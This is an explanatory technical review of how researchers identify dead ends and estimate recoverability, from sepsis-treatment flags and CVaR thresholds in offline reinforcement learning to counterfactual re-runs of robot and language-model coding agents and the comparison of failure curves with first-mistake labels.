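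By definition, whether a state is dead depends on its best treatment. The researchers instead used the median estimate across treatments, because a network can badly misjudge treatments that doctors rarely gave in similar cases, and taking the maximum would pick out the largest overestimates. But the median rule can flag a patient for whom 13 treatments look dangerous and another is sure to work.

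The thresholds are also far from −1. If the estimates were exact, a median Q_D of −0.25 would mean that half of the treatments still left at least a 75% chance of survival. But such networks tend to overestimate the chance of survival, and the training data included extra examples of deaths, so −0.25 is best read as a point on a risk score rather than an exact probability.

The next table shows the share of test-group patients with each flag, by time before the end of the record. The yellow columns exclude patients with a red flag.

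| Hours before the end | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors, but 78% of the patients who died had no red flag four hours before death. The rule also raised red flags for individual treatments, flagging 12.2% of those given to patients a day before they died, compared with 0.6% of those given to survivors.

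These results show that the flags track risk, but they can't show that a flagged patient was beyond saving. A flagged patient who survived was not at a dead end when flagged, and one who died might have survived under different treatment. Some of the recorded deaths also followed a decision to withdraw life support. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading even red flags as "mathematical dead-ends with full precision".

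Their analysis of first flags supports this caution. It covered every test patient with at least 24 hours of records before the first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. Of these 151 patients, 77 survived. On average, treatments with better estimated values were available than the ones doctors gave.

A flag's duration is more informative, because a real dead end is permanent. About a third of the patients who died remained red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. If a red flag later clears, either the estimate was wrong or the patient was in danger but could still recover.

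### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that expected values are too optimistic for identifying dead ends. They instead use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Their networks estimate the whole distribution of possible total rewards. To compute the CVaR for α = 0.1, they draw 1,000 values from this distribution and average the lowest 100. They also add a training penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the data.

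In records of 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, they report warnings 10 hours earlier on average than with the older method and a 20% relative increase in the area under the ROC curve, from 0.663 to 0.791. This area is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

When the only outcomes are success and failure, CVaR has a simple formula. The total is −1 with probability p (failure) and 0 otherwise (success), and we order these outcomes from worst to best.

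- If p ≥ α, the worst share α consists entirely of failures, and its average is −1.
- If p < α, failures make up a fraction p/α of the worst share, and its average is −p/α.

Both cases together give

CVaR_α = −min(1, p/α).

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) derives the same expression for classification errors, and *It begins with a boundary* (2023) derives it for any event that either happens or doesn't. When the reward is +1 for success, the CVaR is 1 − min(1, p/α), so the second network adds no information if both are exact.

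A rule that raises a flag when the CVaR is −c or lower, with c between 0 and 1, therefore raises it when p ≥ cα, which is an ordinary threshold on the probability of failure. The same threshold applies to the median over an odd number of treatments, because the formula never reverses the treatments' order.

In Life-Gate, Killian and colleagues used α = 0.1 and a threshold of −0.5, which corresponds to a failure probability of 5%. For the older method they used a threshold of −0.15, which corresponds to 15%. Over 10,000 runs of two deliberately poor routes, their method warned three steps earlier on average. If both methods had perfect estimates, the older one would give the same warnings with its threshold set at −0.05.

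The formula also shows what a small α conceals. The table applies it to the database repair, with p = 1 − P*(s).

| State | Failure probability, p | CVaR, α = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Wrong diagnosis adopted | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −1 |
| Backup mostly corrupted | 0.98 | −0.98 | −1 | −1 |
| Backup deleted | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

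With α = 0.5, the near-dead end has the same value as the dead end. With α = 0.1, the wrong diagnosis also has that value, even though the best policy succeeds from there 90% of the time. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) describes the same effect in classification, where all models score the same once their error rates exceed the tail share.

Killian and colleagues point out that capping an action's probability at 1 + CVaR still satisfies the security condition, because the CVaR is never higher than the expected value. But with α = 0.1, the cap would forbid every action after the wrong diagnosis.

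### Where the improvement comes from

The area under the ROC curve is computed across all thresholds, so moving the threshold can't increase it. With perfect estimates, averaging over the worst outcomes would leave the area unchanged or reduce it by creating ties. The rise from 0.663 to 0.791 must therefore come from better estimates of risk.

Killian and colleagues' comparisons support this. Adding only the training penalty to the older method raised the area to 0.769, more than four fifths of the total gain, without any averaging over worst outcomes. Learning the whole distribution without the penalty raised it to 0.774. The better estimates were especially useful when data were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, the full method scored 0.685 and the older one 0.535. Training can also be too cautious. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight from 0.035 to more than 0.2, their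 method did worse than the older one.

The ten-hour gain is harder to interpret because the timing comparison used fixed thresholds, −0.5 for the new method and −0.15 for the old. A more sensitive alarm goes off earlier for everyone, and here the new method also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar margin. The next table shows how many patients were flagged at any point in their records. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 patients with the same death rate of 13.5%.

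| Method | Deaths without a flag | Survivors flagged | Missed deaths per 1,000 | Flagged survivors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 59.3% | 11.0% | 80 | 95 |
| New method, α = 1 | 41.9% | 16.3% | 57 | 141 |
| New method, α = 0.5 | 22.8% | 34.0% | 31 | 294 |
| New method, α = 0.05 | 4.8% | 79.9% | 6 | 691 |

The row for α = 1 is further evidence that the estimates changed. At α = 1 the CVaR is the expected value, so the new method's threshold is a failure probability of 50%, compared with 15% for the older method. If both methods had perfect estimates, the new one would flag fewer patients, but it flagged more.

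The older method flagged 11% of survivors over their whole records, while the 2021 study flagged fewer than 2% at each listed time. The data sets differ, but we should expect a gap in this direction because every new measurement is another chance for a false alarm. An evaluator who checks an agent after every command faces the same problem.

The table can also help in choosing the line. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.5 catches 26 more deaths per 1,000 patients and flags 153 more survivors, or about 6 for each additional death caught. Going on to α = 0.05 flags about 16 more survivors for each additional death caught. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to an extra blood test, but not if it leads to a risky drug. Some flagged survivors may have lived because staff noticed the danger and acted, so they may not all have been false alarms.

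### Thresholds that hand over control

In some systems, crossing the threshold switches control to a different policy. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a robot with two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward. Before each action by the task policy, a safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a later safety violation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

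Thananjeyan and colleagues tune the threshold. In a simulated task where a robot arm must extract one block without toppling the others, violations stayed fairly low over a range of thresholds, as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* derives a threshold instead. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that failure follows within H steps of entering a dead end. Under the safest possible recovery policy, an action that leads into a dead end has a discounted risk of at least γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor, and an action that leads to a safe state has zero risk. Allowing only actions with a risk below γᴴ therefore keeps the agent out of every dead end. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.35 for H = 10 but about 0.00003 for H = 100, which a learned critic could hardly distinguish from zero.

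This threshold is needed only because of discounting. Without randomness, the best chance of avoiding failure from any state is either zero or one, so near-dead ends don't exist. With randomness, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, when γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the rule allows an action with a 50% chance of leading to a dead end where failure takes ten steps, because the discounted risk is only 0.17.

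The paper's main criticism of Recovery RL is that its critic judges an action's risk by assuming the agent will keep following its current policy. The paper gives the example of a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that they are dangerous and avoids them. Suppose the beginner leaves the road 30% of the time and an expert 1% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, a critic that judges by the beginner's driving bans narrow roads, while one that judges by the expert's allows them. The ban also prevents the beginner from collecting the experience that would correct the estimate. For a given threshold, a critic that judges by the safest possible policy allows every action that one judging by the current policy would allow, because the safest policy's risk is never higher.

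Judging a state by what the expert could do is reasonable only if the expert takes over. A beginner driving alone would still leave the road 30% of the time. The criticism is also slightly inaccurate, because Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, so its estimates already reflect some of the benefit of being rescued. But this combined behaviour can be much worse than the best possible, especially early in training.

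Experiments with simulated robots suggest that the mislabelling can be severe. In the simplest environment, an ordinary trained policy violated the safety rules in 4.3% of test episodes. Adding either safety mechanism reduced this to zero over 500 episodes, but the Recovery RL mechanism overrode the policy in 41.7% of steps, compared with 0.9% for the dead-end mechanism. When the researchers trained complete systems, the dead-end version earned more reward than Recovery RL in all five environments, though it had a higher violation rate in two of them. The two versions also learn their critics differently, so some of the improvement may again come from better estimates of risk.

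## How can recoverability be estimated by re-running a language-model agent?

A learned critic can misjudge a state without anyone noticing. For an agent that works inside software, researchers can often estimate the success probability V(h) more directly, by returning the agent to an earlier point of a run and letting it try again:

1. Choose a point in a recorded run, and restore the environment and the history h as they were at that point.
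2. Let the same agent continue to the end with the steps it had left.
3. Repeat this n times, with fresh random sampling each time.
4. Check each result with the task's own test, and count the successes, k.

If k of n continuations from h succeed, the fraction k/n estimates V(h). For example, if 2 of 10 continuations deliver a complete database after the repair agent has adopted the wrong diagnosis, the estimate is 0.2. Repeating this at successive steps gives a curve of V over the run. Shen and colleagues do this for failed coding runs.

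### Restoring a saved point

The continuations are informative only if the restored copy behaves like the original. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses continuations to train coding agents, requires that any fixed sequence of actions have the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. For a coding agent, that state includes the files, the conversation and the output of earlier tool calls.

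In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) study agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before each experiment, they re-execute every recorded action up to the chosen point and check that every observation matches the original byte for byte.

Matching the physical state alone may not be enough to restore a saved point. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robots, replayed 3,000 saved points and reproduced the robots' joint movements exactly. A stricter test then showed that, in tasks with simulated sensor noise, the restored robots received different observations than in the original run. The researchers fixed the fault and reran the affected continuations.

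Continuations also take a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues sampled one continuation from each of up to four steps per run, which raised the computing time for 24,000 training runs from 188 to 321 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. This was still worthwhile because their agent solved 41.7% of test tasks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training over the same time. One continuation gives little information about any one step, but the noise averages out over thousands of training runs. An evaluator assessing one step of one run needs many more continuations from that step.

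### Hard and soft labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define two ways to turn a set of continuations into a label. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, and is meant to indicate whether V(h) is above zero. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, which estimates V(h).

The hard label depends on how many continuations the researchers run. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

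1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each continuation succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% for 8 continuations and 81% for 32. A study with 8 continuations would therefore usually label such a state lost, and a study with 32 would usually label it recoverable. The soft label averages 0.05 in both studies and is more precise with 32 continuations.

The table shows how often each state of the database repair would get a hard label of 1.

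| State | V(s) | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Wrong diagnosis adopted | 0.20 | 59.0% | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Backup mostly corrupted | 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| Backup deleted | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Running more continuations makes the hard label better at identifying strict dead ends but worse at showing how likely the agent is to succeed. With 32 continuations, the label is almost always the same for the clean state and the wrong-diagnosis state, even though the agent is three and a half times as likely to succeed from the clean state.

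If the restored state matches the original and the final check is correct, a hard label of 1 proves that the state was not a dead end, because at least one re-run reached the goal from it.

### What a series of failures can show

A hard label of 0 proves much less than a hard label of 1. If all n continuations fail, we can only calculate an upper bound on the chance of success.

The exact one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

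The Wilson bound, a common approximation, is the largest p for which the observed fraction lies at most 1.645 standard errors below p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so with no successes the bound is 2.71/(n + 2.71).

| Failures in a row | Wilson upper bound | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 52.7% |
| 8 | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| 24 | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

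After 24 failures, then, the agent may still have a 10% chance of success. The Wilson bound is slightly too low, because a state with a 10.1% chance of success produces 24 failures in a row about 8% of the time. An evaluator needs 299 failures and no successes to bring the exact bound down to 1%, and about three million failures and no successes to bring it down to one in a million.

No number of failures brings the bound to zero, so sampling can show that this agent's chance of success is below some stated level, but not that a state is dead in the strict sense. Proving that requires using the environment's rules. Dokme and colleagues, for example, showed from the code that no available operation could repair 15 of their errors. A low bound on V(h) is also weak evidence about P*(s), since a better agent might succeed easily from the same point.

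### Which label trains a better reward model?

Researchers have compared the two labels most directly in work on process reward models, which score each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to choose between candidate solutions or to train other models. Paying people to label every step is expensive, so Wang and colleagues had a language model complete the solution several times from each step and based the labels on the final answers.

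To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard label agreed with the human one 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, and they suspect false positives. This fits the formula for the hard label, under which a wrong step that the model can still get to the right answer from 5% of the time becomes more likely to pass as correct as the number of continuations grows. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as continuations were added. But reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and Wang and colleagues used hard labels because they were easier to fit into standard training software.

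About a year later, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), working on Alibaba's Qwen models, labelled 3 million examples using eight continuations per step for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Hard and soft labels gave similar results at first. The team then used another language model to find the first mistake in each solution, and kept only the 1.5 million examples where its answer matched the labels from the continuations. On this filtered data, hard labels were clearly better, both for choosing the best of eight solutions and for finding the first wrong step.

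The team also used the unfiltered data to test thresholds between the two kinds of label. They counted a step as correct only if the share of successful continuations exceeded a threshold, which they raised from 1/8 to 7/8 in increments of 1/8. The reward model did worse on both tests as the threshold rose. They therefore recommend a threshold of zero, so that a step counts as wrong only if all eight continuations fail.

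This result favours hard labels for detecting errors, which is a different task from measuring recoverability. A correct step in a difficult problem may lead to the right answer only 20% of the time. A soft label of 0.2 accurately reflects the model's chance of success but makes the correct step look bad, whereas the hard label will usually be 1. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between a reward model, which scores the current step, and a value model, which predicts future success. The filter may also have helped hard labels in particular, by removing many wrong steps from which the model had recovered by luck.

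Even for detecting errors, labels based on continuations were a poor substitute for human labels. In an early trial, reward models trained on hard labels and on soft labels both scored 40.2 out of 100 on a test that combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. A model trained on a smaller set of human labels scored 56.5.

### Recovery in mathematical reasoning

A hard label can also apply to a whole failed solution. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. Another language model, with human checks, marked each segment of the reasoning as valid or invalid. Over 85% of the failures began in the first 30% of the text. For each failed solution, they sampled several new continuations from the last valid segment. They called the failure "locally recoverable" if at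 least one continuation reached the right answer. More than 20% of failures met this definition.

That share could only stay the same or grow if the researchers added continuations. Because the continuations start from the last valid segment, before the mistake, the share measures how often the model could have avoided the error. Measuring recovery from the error would require continuations that start after it. The remaining failures weren't dead ends, because a perfect solver with enough space left could finish the problem from any valid beginning. P*(s) was therefore presumably close to 1 in all of them, and the small model lacked the skill to finish.

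Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, report both kinds of measurement on the same data. They stopped two models every 256 tokens on mathematics problems, asked for an answer, and compared it with the answers the models gave after each of four 256-token continuations. The table covers the points where the immediate answer was wrong.

| Model | Average share of continuations that corrected the answer | Points where at least one of four did |
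|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 26.0% |

The gap between the columns is surprisingly small. If every wrong answer from Qwen3-8B had the same 26.6% chance of correction, at least one of four independent continuations would succeed 71% of the time. The observed rate was only 35.7%, so the chances were very uneven. No continuation helped at most of these points, while an average of about three in four succeeded at the others. For data like these, hard and soft labels usually agree, and they differ mainly where the chance of success is low but not negligible.

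Continuing also carried a small risk. When the immediate answer was right, generating another 256 tokens made it wrong 1.4% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 1.9% for the DeepSeek model. An evaluator who looks only at failed runs would miss these errors.

### Four continuations and a cut-off of 0.1

Robot researchers use the same procedure to judge whether an alarm comes in time. Rogers, Lin and Brown (*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove, they ran continuations from 838 points in 51 failed runs, usually four from each point. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested point after which every estimated chance of success is at most 0.1.

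With four continuations, the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a cut-off of 0.1 just separates states where all four failed from states where at least one succeeded. A state with a 25% chance of success per continuation would fall below the cut-off 32% of the time.

Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that a single estimate is coarse. One success in four is compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 5% to 70%. The method is more reliable than this suggests because it requires all later estimates to stay low too. If the chance were still 25% at each of five later points, all 20 continuations from those points would fail only 0.3% of the time. The evidence is weakest near the end of a run, where few later points remain.

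They also found two ways in which the continuations could mislead. One was the time limit of 520 steps the robot had for each task. Continuations with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded only 0.2% of the time, compared with 18–23% when 200 were left. A low estimate late in a run may therefore reflect only a lack of time, and for one of their main comparisons the researchers excluded points of no return after step 420.

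The continuations also changed the agent's behaviour. In the original runs, the robot always took the action its model rated most likely, so a faithful continuation would have repeated the recorded failure. To get varied results, the researchers let it sample its actions at random. In one original run, the robot got stuck against the roof of a microwave, but it shook free in some continuations. In other situations, random sampling made the robot drop objects more often. The estimates therefore describe a slightly different agent from the one that failed.

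### A deliberately cautious estimate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues designed their estimate to avoid calling a state recoverable because of a few lucky continuations. They start from a standard prior for an unknown probability, update it with the k successes observed in n continuations, and take the 25th percentile of the resulting beta distribution, which has parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. Three successes in four continuations give an estimate of about 0.58, compared with a raw success rate of 0.75.

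Their main criterion for a recoverable state is an estimate of at least 0.5. They run four continuations from each saved point, and increase the number to 16 if the result is close to the criterion. A state meets the criterion with three successes out of four, or ten out of 16.

The extra continuations matter because the test is whether any point in a run was recoverable, and a typical run has about 28 saved points. Suppose the true chance of success is 25% at every point. With four continuations per point, at least one point would meet the criterion by luck 77% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time with 16 continuations.

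To check the original method, the researchers ran 32 continuations from every saved point in 20 failed runs. When the robot simply carried on, the new verdicts differed from the original ones at only 9 of 560 points, and none of the 20 runs changed in whether it was ever judged recoverable.

For one of their robot models, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a recoverable point if the robot carried on as before. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a short script, which made it pause, release its grip if necessary and pull back before trying again. But when the researchers weakened the same model by adding noise to its movements, the number of recoverable runs fell from 51 of 87 without the script to 41 with it.

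As with the PocketOS database, whether a run is judged recoverable depends on which actions are included. Two options are a tiny sample of what the robot could do, so the other 32 of the 66 runs may have been recoverable in ways that nobody tried.

### Replaying the original action

Continuations can also test whether a proposed correction would have made a failed run succeed. Canale and Soulis gave 13 language models the full record of a failed run and asked each to name one step and one replacement action. They then restored the state before that step, executed the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times.

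A high success rate doesn't prove that the correction helped, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. As a control, the researchers restored the same state, executed the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times. Each correction's score is its success rate minus the control's success rate. The control estimates V(h) after the original action, so the score estimates how much the correction raised the agent's chance of success.

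One test of the control replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps. Although this "correction" changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Subtracting the control gave a score of −0.6 percentage points, close to the expected zero. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a score of 51.3 points (95% interval: 40 to 63).

The 27.7% success rate is striking because Canale and Soulis had tried to select failures that the agent would repeat. They had restarted each failed run from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept the run only if at most one of five continuations succeeded. The 62 runs they kept had an average success rate of 3.5% in this test. Selection explains some of the gap, since a run with a true success rate of 30% has a 53% chance of passing the filter. The agent's chance of success also varied with the starting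 point, so a control for the whole run would be less accurate than one for the specific step.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed a better email at step 43. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five in the control, so the score was 80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. All five of its continuations failed, while three of five succeeded in the control, so its score was −60 points. Without the control, this correction would have seemed to make no difference, though it probably removed a good chance of success.

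Each group has only five continuations, so the scores for single corrections are very noisy, but the averages over 62 runs are much more reliable. In five of the runs, none of the 13 models' corrections led to success. Canale and Soulis point out that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which no single replacement action can repair, so these runs may still have been recoverable with two or three replacements.

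## What do measured success curves of failed coding runs show?

Shen and colleagues estimated the success probability V(h) at many points in 107 failed runs by two coding agents. Each curve starts at the agent's chance of solving the task and ends at zero. Its shape shows whether the agent lost that chance in one step or in many.

### From 1,200 runs to 47 curves

Shen and colleagues drew 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. Two agents, both using the same simple command-line program, each tried every task eight times, with a limit of 100 steps per run. The agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 68% of its 1,200 runs, and the one running on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 34%.

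The researchers kept only tasks that an agent had solved in two to six of its eight runs. If an agent almost always fails a task, its chance of success starts low and can't fall much, and if it almost always succeeds, its failures are too rare to be typical. This left 21 tasks for the larger agent and 44 for the smaller one, with at most three failed runs per task.

They restored each run by re-executing its recorded commands, and dropped the run if its output or changed files differed from the record in more than harmless details such as timestamps. 47 of the larger agent's 64 runs and 60 of the smaller agent's 81 passed this check.

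They then spent continuations where these would be most informative:

1. Run eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where two neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, test the steps in between to narrow down the drop.
3. Increase the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. At the first tested point where every continuation failed, increase the number to 24. If the upper 95% bound on V(h) is below 0.15, accept the point, then search backwards for the earliest step that also passes. This is the point of no return.

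One success in 24 continuations would raise the bound to 0.19, so a point passes only if all 24 fail. Each curve for the larger agent took an average of 331 continuations, including 55 that tested steps language models had marked as mistakes. The two sets of curves together took more than 36,000 continuations.

### Cliffs and erosion

Shen and colleagues describe the shape of a curve by its concentration, which is the largest single drop divided by the sum of all drops. A failure is a cliff if the concentration is at least 0.5, and erosion otherwise. The failed database repair would be a cliff, because adopting the wrong diagnosis accounts for 71% of the loss. If the agent had lost its chance of success in four equal steps, the concentration would be 0.25.

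Raw estimates rise and fall by chance, and every false dip adds to the sum, which makes cliffs look like erosion. The researchers therefore calculate the concentration from a smoothed curve that can never rise. On 2,000 artificial curves with known shapes, this raised the share they classified correctly from 49% to 92%. The smoothing also hides real recoveries. They found these in two of the larger agent's 47 runs. In one of the two, two of eight continuations from step 60 succeeded, compared with all eight from step 70.

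Erosion was about twice as common as cliffs for both agents. The last two rows of the table divide the runs by length, using Shen and colleagues' figures for each run.

| | Larger agent | Smaller agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a curve | 47 | 60 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosion | 30 | 40 |
| Erosion among runs that lasted all 100 steps | 13 of 18 | 36 of 44 |
| Erosion among shorter runs | 17 of 29 | 4 of 16 |

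One of the clearest drops in success rate occurred in a task on the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of the 32 continuations started after step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 started after step 6 did. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent ran it because it had decided that the fault lay in a different part of the code.

In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the chance of success eroded gradually. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, and the agent reached the point of no return only at step 28. Between those steps, it kept pursuing a wrong idea about which function caused the problem. The largest single drop accounted for just 20% of the loss.

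A definition based on one fatal step therefore suits only a minority of these failures. In a run that erodes, one can still ask when the agent's chance of success became negligible, but no single step accounts for most of the loss. Cliffs and erosions are also not sharply divided, since four of the larger agent's 17 cliffs have a concentration of 0.50 and two of its erosions have 0.48 and 0.49.

Even on a cliff, the agent may still have a real chance of success after the largest drop. In one cliff, the largest drop came at step 14 and the point of no return at step 91. The median gap between the two was 2 steps on cliffs and 13 steps in erosion.

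Few of these drops can have led to a dead end in the strict sense. The larger agent only read something in 81% of the steps with the largest drop, and it edited a file in 6%. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit. Reading a file doesn't damage a project, so a better agent could have continued from the same point, and the best goal probability P*(s) can hardly have changed. Most of these failures resemble the wrong diagnosis in the database repair more than the deleted backup.

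The smaller agent had a different kind of cliff. In 9 of its 20, the chance of success fell most at the last step, when the agent submitted work that failed the tests. Submitting is irreversible, so these runs did have a fatal step. But the agent still had a fair chance just before it submitted, and might have succeeded if it had sampled its next action again.

Some of the erosion comes from the step limit rather than bad decisions. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so an agent that makes no progress loses some of its chance of success with every command. This probably explains why the smaller agent's erosion occurs almost entirely in runs that lasted all 100 steps. The larger agent ran out of steps in 31% of its continuations, and the smaller one in 58%.

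To separate the two effects, Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage of the measurement on ten runs of each agent, this time giving every continuation a full 100 steps. For the larger agent, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four. For the smaller agent, it moved later in all ten. The larger agent's curves are therefore better evidence of where decisions went wrong.

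### Why the largest drop is hard to locate

Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. To test how reliably their method locates it, they treated each of the larger agent's smoothed curves as the truth, generated artificial continuations from it, and reran the whole procedure 20 times. The procedure found the correct step in 28% of these trials and came within three steps in 47%. It found the exact step more often for cliffs (39%) than for erosion (22%).

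The cause is sampling error. If the true chance of success is about 0.3, an estimate from 32 continuations has a standard error of 0.08, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.11. A drop of 0.20 can easily look smaller than a neighbouring drop of 0.10. Halving the error would take four times as many continuations. More continuations would help least in erosion, where several drops may be almost equal.

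The point of no return is more stable because finding it only requires comparing the agent's remaining chance of success with a fixed bound, not ranking many similar drops. Its exact position can still vary. If the true chance of success at some step is 5%, there is a 29% chance that all 24 continuations fail, so the procedure may accept that step in one study and a later one in the next.

The definition of the point of no return also requires the upper bound to stay below 0.15 at every later step, but the procedure doesn't check this. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the procedure placed the point of no return at step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The run had evidently recovered before it failed in its last few steps. Rogers, Lin and Brown's rule for robots would have avoided this error, because it requires all later estimates to stay low.

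### Where first-mistake labels fall

In most work on locating failures, a person or a language model marks the first mistake by reading the record of a run rather than re-running the agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, a collection of 1,423 agent runs with such labels. The paper defines a mistake as a decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and that leads the task away from a solution.

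Shen and colleagues gave the Traverse instructions to four OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and compared the labels with the curves. A person with a software-engineering background also labelled 30 of the larger agent's failed runs. The table shows where the labels fell. "At the largest drop" includes cases where the researchers could only narrow the drop to a few steps.

| Position of the label | Four models, larger agent | Four models, smaller agent | Human, larger agent |
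|---|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 88 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 72 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 43 | 10 |
| Total labels | 162 | 217 | 23 |

Some of the mismatch must come from the curves, since the method often misplaces the largest drop. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second test, with at least 16 continuations from just before a labelled step and at least 16 from just after it. Of the 95 steps that the four models had marked in the larger agent's runs, 64 showed no drop, 27 showed a drop of less than 0.2, and 4 showed a larger one. Of the 10 human-labelled steps tested, 5 showed no drop.

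This is good evidence that few of the labelled steps lowered the agent's chance of success by much, because the test would seldom miss a large drop. It doesn't prove that the 64 steps were harmless. With 16 continuations on each side, a true fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would show up as no drop about a third of the time. A label after the point of no return also can't show much of a drop, because the chance of success is already near zero.

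Some models may mark a late step because a wrong idea is easiest to recognise once the agent acts on it, which can be long after the idea has lowered the chance of success. In a run on the Python library Requests, the agent decided at step 24 that a security fix in Python explained the fault, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test this theory. Its success rate fell from 6 of 16 before step 25 to 2 of 24 after it. The two GPT-6 models marked step 24, where the agent stated the theory, one step before the drop. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked step 35, where the agent applied the resulting fix, after it had passed the point of no return.

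The labels are still better than guesses. On average, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of the labels from the two GPT-6 models and 14% within one step of the human labels, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. The GPT-6 models were much worse at recognising runs in which nothing had gone wrong. Each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs by the larger agent and in all 10 by the smaller one. The human marked a mistake in only 1 of the larger agent's 10 successful runs.

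### What the labels are for

A first-mistake label records whether a decision was wrong, not how much it lowered the chance of success. Results from Rahman and colleagues fit this reading. In their software-engineering runs, agents that had made a first mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, so many of those mistakes can't have lowered the chance of success much. Their wording is less consistent. Part of their definition requires that a mistake lead away from "any path that could still solve" the task, which taken literally describes a step into a dead end, yet they also say that a later step can offset a mistake.

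They defend the labels partly by arguing that people can apply them consistently. Two annotators marked each run independently, and their agreement on the step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also acknowledge that choosing a single step is a "modeling choice" that simplifies failures with several causes. By their count, about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point. Shen and colleagues report a higher figure for erosion, 64% for the larger agent, but the two studies use different criteria and runs.

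The labels are also useful for training. Rahman and colleagues used labels of this kind to train Scout, a small model that judges each step of a run. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that the labels help a model recognise good runs, but not that they mark the steps where failed runs lost their chance of success.

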